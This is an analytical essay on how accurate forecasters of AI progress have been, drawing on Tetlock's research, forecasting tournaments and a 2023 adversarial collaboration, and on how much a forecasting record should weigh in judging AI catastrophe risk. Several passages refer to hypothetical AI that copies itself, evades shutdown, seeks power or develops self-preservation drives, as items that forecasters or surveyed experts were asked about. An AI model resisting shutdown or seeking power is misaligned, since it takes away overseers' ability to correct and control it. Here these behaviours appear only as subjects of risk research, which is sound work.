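Before about 2010, the people closest to the technology seem to have expected too much of it. Simon, Good, Moravec and the planners of the Fifth Generation project all predicted advances that did not arrive on time. This pattern may be real, but nobody can show that the forecasters' fields explain it, because hardly any question from that period drew dated predictions from people in several fields and has since been resolved. Simon, Hofstadter and Kurzweil all made predictions about the world chess championship, but they made them in 1957, 1979 and 1990, so Kurzweil had seen 33 more years of chess programs than Simon had. The computer scientists whom Michie polled in 1972 disagreed by decades, even though they shared a field.

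The opposite error, underestimating benchmark scores after about 2020, does appear when several groups answer the same question. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and domain experts gave low probabilities to the scores that AI systems reached. In 2025, LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public all forecast FrontierMath scores that were too low. The main exceptions, Steinhardt and many of AI Digest's respondents, had just seen a surprising result. Because nearly every group underestimated the scores, the error is better evidence about the period than about which field to trust.

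### Whether technical knowledge helped

In the 2022 tournament, domain experts were more accurate than superforecasters on all four AI benchmark questions. Across all 38 resolved questions the two groups were equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and on climate technology the experts were less accurate. Expertise in biology was evidently not enough for a question that was partly about AI, since Epoch AI mentions a study in which biology experts and superforecasters both drastically underestimated how much language models would help people with biological work.

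By 2025 the experts' lead on AI had mostly disappeared. LEAP's superforecasters were about as accurate as its experts on FrontierMath and slightly more accurate on the time horizon. Superforecasters are also not always the more cautious group. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median superforecaster expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45 percent of sales from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the median expert expected 25 percent.

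Superforecasters also gave the earliest date of any group for AI surpassing their own forecasting skill. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat them by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems' forecasts with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" is the wrong word for this prediction. Five months after the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise two years earlier, while the AI systems keep improving.

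The 2028 forecast is unresolved because drawing level does not count as winning. If AI pulls clearly ahead before 2028, every group will have predicted too late a date, but the superforecasters will have been the closest. That would be some evidence that subject knowledge helps, since the superforecasters are the subject experts on this question.

### Capability and use

People who forecast both AI's test scores and its economic effects have tended to make different errors on each. This comparison is cleaner than most because the same people answered both kinds of question at about the same time.

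Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, sorted 69 resolved questions by type. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error could have been due to chance. When Prieto pooled all the questions, the errors cancelled out and the crowd looked unbiased.

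Some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress, as Prieto points out. One concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend largely on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

Respondents to AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 did well on most benchmarks, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half and overestimated public concern. Epoch AI suggests they did worse on real-world effects partly because they didn't have as much good data to extrapolate from. It also quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models get "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict", though the higher-than-expected revenue is evidence against this.

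Forecasting AI test scores accurately does not make someone accurate about AI use, and whether forecasts are too high or too low depends on the kind of use being measured. Forecasters underestimated revenue, while company leaders overestimated how soon hospitals and offices would change.

### Tetlock's experts

The best-known study of whether expertise improves forecasts, Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), covers politics and economics. Tetlock, a psychologist, followed 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism for about twenty years. They made predictions inside and outside their own fields, as WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* describes. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them.

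According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They did no better in their own field than outside it, and years of experience made no difference. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. The economist John Kay adds that the students worked from a one-page summary, and that well-informed amateurs did almost as well as specialists. Being well informed therefore helped a great deal, but specialist knowledge added little. Kay also reports that the more famous experts made worse predictions, which is a reason for caution about any record that consists of famous statements.

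Forecasts that simply extended the recent past were more accurate than the experts' forecasts, and those from more elaborate statistical models were much more accurate still.

Tetlock found that forecasters' thinking style mattered more to their accuracy than their field did. He used Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs" for people who explain everything with one big idea and "foxes" for people who combine many small ones and doubt grand theories. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59 percent of the amount probability theory required, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs.

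*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that among foxes, experts beat people who were forecasting outside their field, while hedgehogs did worse in their own field than outside it. The overall finding that expertise makes no difference may therefore be the average of two opposite effects. Even the best foxes' forecasts explained only about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes.

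The economist Bryan Caplan has objected that Tetlock asked only hard questions. If Tetlock had included easy ones, such as whether an economy would grow by a million percent, experts would have done much better than random guessing. The objection is fair for the comparison with guessing, but it does not explain why simple rules beat experts on the same questions.

### How well AI fits

Forecasts about AI fit Tetlock's findings on expertise fairly well. LEAP's computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar answers, and the 2022 experts had no overall advantage in accuracy.

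The 2022 tournament's results match Tetlock's less well on simple rules. The typical participant did worse than a rule that predicted no change, but that rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. Tetlock's forecasters, by contrast, mostly gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, according to a summary by the investment-research site CXO Advisory, and specialists overpredicted rare events more than amateurs did. A similar tendency among the 2022 experts could help explain why they did better than superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology.

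There is little evidence about thinking style among AI forecasters. Superforecasters are probably the nearest thing to foxes, and they did badly on the 2022 benchmark forecasts. But they later changed their minds more than the experts did, raising their estimate of AI's effect on society by about twice as much between 2025 and 2026.

Kurzweil, with his one idea of exponential growth, comes closest to being one of Tetlock's hedgehogs. Since 2020, people with a different big idea, that larger models would keep improving, have forecast very well. Tetlock's hedgehogs often argued that long-term trends would prove them right, but Collins replies that they believed in different trends and only a few of them could be right. Some hedgehog will therefore always turn out to have backed the right trend.

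Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then split the question into many branches with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. The experts' probabilities added up to 1 for the simple question, but to 1.58 on average for the branches, and to 2.09 among foxes. Imagining many ways for something to happen can apparently lead open-minded people like the foxes to give it too high a probability. This matters for AI, where people rely heavily on detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027*.

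### Why fields are hard to compare

Fields attract people who already share their expectations, so AGI researchers may expect AGI soon because of who joins the field rather than what they learn there. AI Impacts thinks this effect is probably no larger than the gap between groups' forecasts, which is about two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers. Knowledge and optimism both make forecasts more accurate while progress is fast, so an observer can tell them apart only when progress disappoints. Machine-learning researchers expected robots to fold laundry and assemble Lego sets too early, which hints at optimism.

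A field's average forecast also hides most of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. On LEAP, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between individuals and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. A group's median can therefore be a poor guide to its members' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert forecast for 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) was 33 percent, but a quarter of superforecasters, who supposedly expect slower progress, forecast at least 60 percent.

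The choice of questions affects which forecasters look accurate. Epoch AI says AI Digest's survey tracks something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, and about half of the questions were benchmarks chosen with that in mind. The same respondents might have done much worse on questions about warehouse robots or hospital software.

Benchmark questions also produce lopsided errors. Researchers usually write them when a test is new and AI scores are low, and the best score on record cannot fall. Suppose the best score is 7 percent and a forecaster predicts 13 percent. If nothing improves, the forecast is 6 points too high, but if a new method works, it can be 40 or 50 points too low. The largest misses will therefore nearly always make the forecaster look too cautious, and this affects groups that start from the status quo more than others.

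### Four questions out of four

In 2022, domain experts forecast every AI benchmark question more accurately than the other group did, which is the best evidence that technical knowledge helps. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely that result would be if the two groups were equally skilled.

If the questions were independent, each would be a coin toss, and the experts would win all four with a probability of

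(1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6 percent.

That already misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. A sweep by the superforecasters would have been just as notable, and the chance that either group would win all four is 1 in 8.

The questions were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. At the other extreme, if a single cause decided all four questions, the experts would win them all half the time. Suppose there was an even chance that one cause decided everything and an even chance that the questions were independent. The probability of a sweep by the experts would then be

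(1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1/16) = 9/32, or about 28 percent.

The size of the experts' lead adds little, since the same shared cause widened all four margins.

More benchmark questions would help less than one might expect. Let ρ be the correlation between questions in which group does better, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the same group always wins them all. If every pair of questions has the same correlation, n questions carry as much information about the groups' average success as this number of independent ones:

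n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between questions (ρ) is 0.5, four questions provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones. A hundred provide as much as 1.98, and the total cannot exceed 2 however many questions are added.

If experts had a real but modest advantage, doing better on 60 percent of questions, a standard test would need about 150 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If results were correlated across questions at even 0.05, no number of questions would provide as much information as 150 independent ones, because the equivalent number could never exceed 20. Questions from several periods, with different surprises in each, would be far more useful than another hundred AI test scores from the same two years.

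*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) likewise defines forecasting skill as doing well consistently across many questions, because this reduces the role of luck. Few AI surveys have followed the same people for long enough to measure this skill. Only 45 of the roughly 740 researchers in the 2022 survey had also answered in 2016, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, and its questions cover taxis, drug sales and electricity use as well as test scores. The first three depend on regulators, clinical trials and power stations, so a single jump in model ability is less likely to decide all the outcomes.

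## What a forecasting record says about who is right on risk

Someone who correctly predicted AI's capabilities probably understands AI better than someone who didn't, so their view of its dangers seems to deserve more weight. This argument can count against people who worry about AI risk as well as for them, as it did when Ben Garfinkel listed Yudkowsky's failed predictions. How strong the argument is depends on how much a forecasting record reveals about the forecaster's understanding of AI, and on whether that understanding helps in judging danger.

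### From four results to an estimate of risk

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how much a record should count:

odds after the results = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability one group gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other group gave. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the 2022 tournament, the ratio for the four AI results is about 65 to 1 in favour of the domain experts over the superforecasters if the results were independent. If a single surprise caused all four results, the ratio is about 2.8 to 1, roughly that of one typical result.

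If a reader starts out thinking the two groups are equally likely to understand AI better, a ratio of 65 would make the reader 98 percent confident that the experts do, and a ratio of 2.8 would make the reader 74 percent confident. The four results shared a cause, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth.

The reader can then use that confidence to weight the groups' views on danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the tournament's AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and its superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.7 percent. It rises to 2.3 percent if the reader is 74 percent confident in the experts, and to about 3 percent at 98 percent confidence. Even the reading of the record most favorable to the experts less than doubles the estimate,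 because their figure already accounts for most of the equal-weighted average.

The weakest part of the argument is this calculation's assumption that whichever group better understands test scores also has the better estimate of extinction risk.

### The capability and the danger it brings

An AI catastrophe requires an AI capable of causing one, so the risk has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe | capability)

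The last factor is the conditional risk, the chance of a catastrophe if such an AI exists. It depends on what goals AI systems develop, whether people can control them, and how well governments respond to early signs of trouble. Someone who predicted every score on the MATH benchmark correctly could still be wrong about all three.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. By the end of the project, the median member of the concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.12 percent.

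Suppose a skeptic had put the chance of the capability at 30 percent, then raised it to 90 percent after several surprising benchmark results. The skeptic's risk estimate would triple, from 0.12 to 0.36 percent, but the concerned group's would still be 56 times as high. The real skeptics could not have raised their estimates as much, because they already thought the capability was likely. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median answer was 90 percent among skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. Dividing the risk estimates by these figures gives the risk if AI reaches that level, which is roughly 0.13 percent for the skeptics and 23 percent for the concerned group. Almost the whole gap between the groups is therefore in this conditional risk.

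Under a more demanding definition of the capability, differences in capability forecasts would explain more of the gap. Several skeptics thought that the remaining tasks, or physical abilities, would hold AI back for a long time. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. If the two groups put the chance of that happening by 2100 at, say, 80 and 10 percent, the difference would account for a factor of eight and leave a factor of about 21 in the conditional risk. But displacement also depends on whether people keep control of AI, so forecasts of it are only partly about capability.

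The factor of 167 overstates how much informed people usually disagree, since the Forecasting Research Institute chose participants for their opposing views. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was only eight times the superforecasters'. The definition of catastrophe, which covered extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, also widens the gap. The concerned group put the chance of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years at 32 percent, and the skeptics put it at 1 percent. One reader with views close to the concerned group's commented on the institute's summary of the project that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and that the focus on extinction was potentially misleading.

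### Eight weeks of structured argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the 2022 tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The institute found them partly through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

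The participants worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, summarised that person's view and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates of the risk by 2100. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The institute selected 33 for participants to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

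Neither group persuaded the other. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the political response to AI that spring. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Adversarial collaborations often fail to change minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in them described a clear change of belief on either side.

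The table gives median answers to some of the near-term questions. In each cell, the concerned group's figure comes first and the skeptics' second.

| By 2030 | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe risk if yes | Catastrophe risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
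| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or one of a few similar problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% |

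Each group would learn most from its own side changing its mind. If the safety researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median skeptic's view wouldn't change. Finding out whether the researchers had become much less worried would be expected to widen the disagreement between a typical pair from the two groups by about 10 percent.

The question about AI copying itself and evading shutdown would narrow the gap more than any other, but only by about 5 percent on average. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant who puts it at 22.9 percent. If evaluators find these abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5 percent and the skeptic would barely move, widening the gap. If evaluators don't find them, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4 percent. Together, the two considered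 the second outcome much more likely, so the gap would shrink by about one percentage point on average.

Expected changes in a low estimate are small partly because the average of a person's possible future estimates has to equal their present one. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance therefore can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 percent. A skeptic's estimate could still change a great deal after an event they thought unlikely. If evaluators found that AI could evade shutdown, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, and the ratio between the groups' estimates would fall from 167 to 25.

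The mathematics question was resolved early, in September 2026, when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. This was one of the most surprising advances in AI, and the skeptics had thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did. They therefore had the better Brier score, 0.64 against 0.81 (lower is better). But by their own figures, neither group should now change its view of the risk of catastrophe much.

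Participants disagreed even more about what rapid economic growth would mean for AI risk. The concerned group gave a median chance of 43 percent that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2 percent. Every concerned participant gave it a higher chance than any skeptic did. But of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and others thought it would show that people had learned to control it. An accurate forecast of AI-driven growth would therefore not show which group was right about the risk.

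People's statements about how they would change their minds may also be unreliable. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to affect their estimates very little, yet policy news changed several of their estimates during the project. When the group spent ten minutes on another question, its median answer was that two increasingly deadly AI disasters before 2030 would raise the risk of an existential catastrophe, but when people later spent an hour on it, the median answer was that the disasters would lower the risk.

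### Whether the errors share a root

Proponents can reply that the same assumption may shape a forecaster's estimates of both the chance of a capability and the conditional risk, even though the formula separates them. Someone who underestimated benchmark scores because they assumed the world usually changes slowly may be underestimating the danger for the same reason. In that case, their low forecasts are some evidence that their risk estimate is too low as well.

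Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics in their study relied on how slowly societies usually change and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought AI was too unusual for most base rates to help, although it did use one, how often large animals died out after humans arrived. One concerned participant lowered their risk estimate after learning more about how often that had happened.

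Skeptics also said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. An outcome that requires five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance, has a probability of about 3 percent, whether that outcome is extinction or survival. Estimates of the risk therefore depend heavily on which outcome a person treats as the default, and benchmark scores are little help in choosing it.

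If skeptics' capability forecasts and risk estimates both rely on base rates, the forecasting record matters more to the dispute over risk, but perhaps only modestly. Suppose a skeptic gives a one-in-ten chance that base rates are generally misleading about AI, and would put the risk at 5 percent if they are and 0.1 percent if they aren't, for an overall estimate of 0.59 percent. If the four benchmark results are 2.8 times as likely when base rates are misleading as when they aren't, the one-in-ten chance rises to 24 percent. The risk estimate then roughly doubles to about 1.3 percent, which is still far below 20 percent.

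Even this may be too generous to proponents. Some superforecasters missed the scores because they hadn't heard about Minerva's result, and not knowing about one news story is weak evidence about how well they judge danger. Caution also led them to good forecasts on most of the tournament's other questions.

Researchers could test whether people misjudge AI progress and AI risk for the same reason by comparing their errors in forecasting AI benchmarks with their estimates of the risk if capable AI is built. The 2022 tournament found no clear link between accuracy and views on risk, but most of its questions had nothing to do with AI benchmarks, so it didn't test this. Researchers could also check whether people who are surprised by AI's progress become more worried about what capable AI would do, as Hofstadter did. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel have already moved their AGI dates closer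 to the experts'. If base rates misled them about both when AGI will arrive and how much harm it would cause, their estimates of that harm should rise as well.

Forecasts of how AI systems will behave would provide more direct evidence. The collaboration's skeptics gave a 5 percent chance that by 2030 developers would try to shut down an expensive AI system of their own after it sought power, for example by taking over a bank account or a weapons system. The concerned group gave 30 percent. If such incidents happen often, the skeptics will have underestimated them, as others underestimated test scores. If they hardly ever happen, the concerned group will have been too pessimistic about behaviour, whatever its record on capabilities. Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, and the institute has left open how far the more accurate side should be trusted about 2100.

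### What separates the experts

Field's 2025 survey suggests that experts' views about AI's abilities are related to their views about its dangers. Experts tended to fall into two clusters. Those in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. The belief that AGI is too far away to worry about was also strongly correlated with other beliefs in the survey.

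The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

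The groups differed on whether current methods could produce AGI, but they differed more on whether people could switch AI off. They were fairly close on whether AI would want to preserve itself. The sample included so few safety researchers that the exact gaps mean little, but the pattern suggests that many unworried experts accept that AI may develop troublesome drives but expect people to be able to deal with them.

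Field also asked the experts how well they knew the ideas behind these worries. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. A third knew as little about the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

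Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the survey can't show that reading changes minds. The adversarial collaboration is a better test, though a small one. Its skeptics read the case for concern, questioned AI risk experts and could summarise the arguments, yet their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity may explain why some experts dismiss the danger, but not why people who have studied the arguments for weeks remain skeptical. Safety researchers also have something to learn, since those in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning than their colleagues were.

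### Right direction, disputed speed

In November 2026 Williams proposed a way to give proponents credit for their record without accepting all their conclusions. He describes their outlook as three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams thinks proponents are right about the direction of change in each claim but may be wrong about its speed and scale.

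He calls his position responsible scepticism. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly, and he rejects the idea that human abilities are beyond machines in principle, as well as confident predictions that progress is about to stop. Compared with proponents, he expects AI to improve itself more slowly, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and society to change more gradually. One of his reasons is that proponents predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years, and claims like that are usually wrong.

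Proponents' best answer is that many forecasters were wrong about how fast AI would improve. In 2022, superforecasters and experts both expected AI scores on the MATH benchmark to rise, but the scores rose faster than either group expected. Williams himself cites METR's assessment that AI is probably already speeding up Anthropic's progress. If so, the pace of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to the pace of AI.

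Skeptics can answer that these measurements cover only AI and AI research, while Williams's doubt extends to the rest of the world. Proponents have done worst at predicting how governments and other institutions would change. A slower transformation would also give people time to notice and fix failures, which would lower the conditional risk. A forecaster could therefore predict AI's eventual abilities correctly and still badly misjudge the danger.

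The groups in the adversarial collaboration differed largely as Williams describes. They estimated the chance of several bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group gave a median of 35 percent for the period before 2100 and only 4 percent for the next nine centuries. The skeptics gave 7.6 percent before 2100, 12 percent in the following century and 20 percent after that. Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group's estimate was 40 percent and the skeptics' was 30 percent. The skeptics therefore also saw a substantial risk from AI, though the list includes outcomes much less severe than extinction.

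Williams also accepts that none of his arguments for skepticism is decisive, and he thinks the possibility that proponents are right should weigh heavily on public decisions. Even a small chance that they are right greatly raises a skeptic's estimate of the risk. If a skeptic gives the concerned group a one-in-ten chance of being right and weights the collaboration's two medians accordingly, the estimate is about 2.1 percent, more than 17 times the skeptics' median. Some of the skeptics already thought a 1 percent risk was high. One argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity as to a 25 percent chance.

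### Weighting forecasters by question

Readers can give different forecasters the most weight on different questions, instead of trusting one person or field on everything.

| Question | Forecasts to weight most | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| AI test scores in the next year or two | People who follow the field closely, checked against recent trends | One advance can make many forecasts right or wrong together |
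| Robots that handle objects | Roboticists who publish dated predictions, such as Brooks | Brooks was years too late on driverless taxis |
| AI companies' revenue | Extrapolations of recent growth | Growth will slow at some point |
| Use by hospitals, offices and governments | People who study how organisations adopt technology | Software companies adopted AI much faster than others |
| How AI systems behave when tested or given more freedom | Forecasters with dated predictions about behaviour, once enough of those resolve | Few such records exist |
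| Catastrophe if very capable AI exists | No group by track record | Nobody has a record on this |

For the last question, a range represents the uncertainty better than a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. It compares the problem to a die that has a star on one face and may have stars on up to three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six, and imagining rolls of the die doesn't narrow that range.

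A reader could use the collaboration's two conditional risks, 0.13 and 23 percent, as such a range, though the truth might lie outside it. If the reader puts the chance of the capability at 30 percent, the overall risk is between 0.04 and 7 percent. If proponents' record on capabilities persuades the reader to raise that chance to 90 percent, the overall risk is between 0.12 and about 20 percent. Both ends have tripled, but the top is still about 170 times the bottom. Narrowing the range would take evidence about how AI systems behave and how well people control them.
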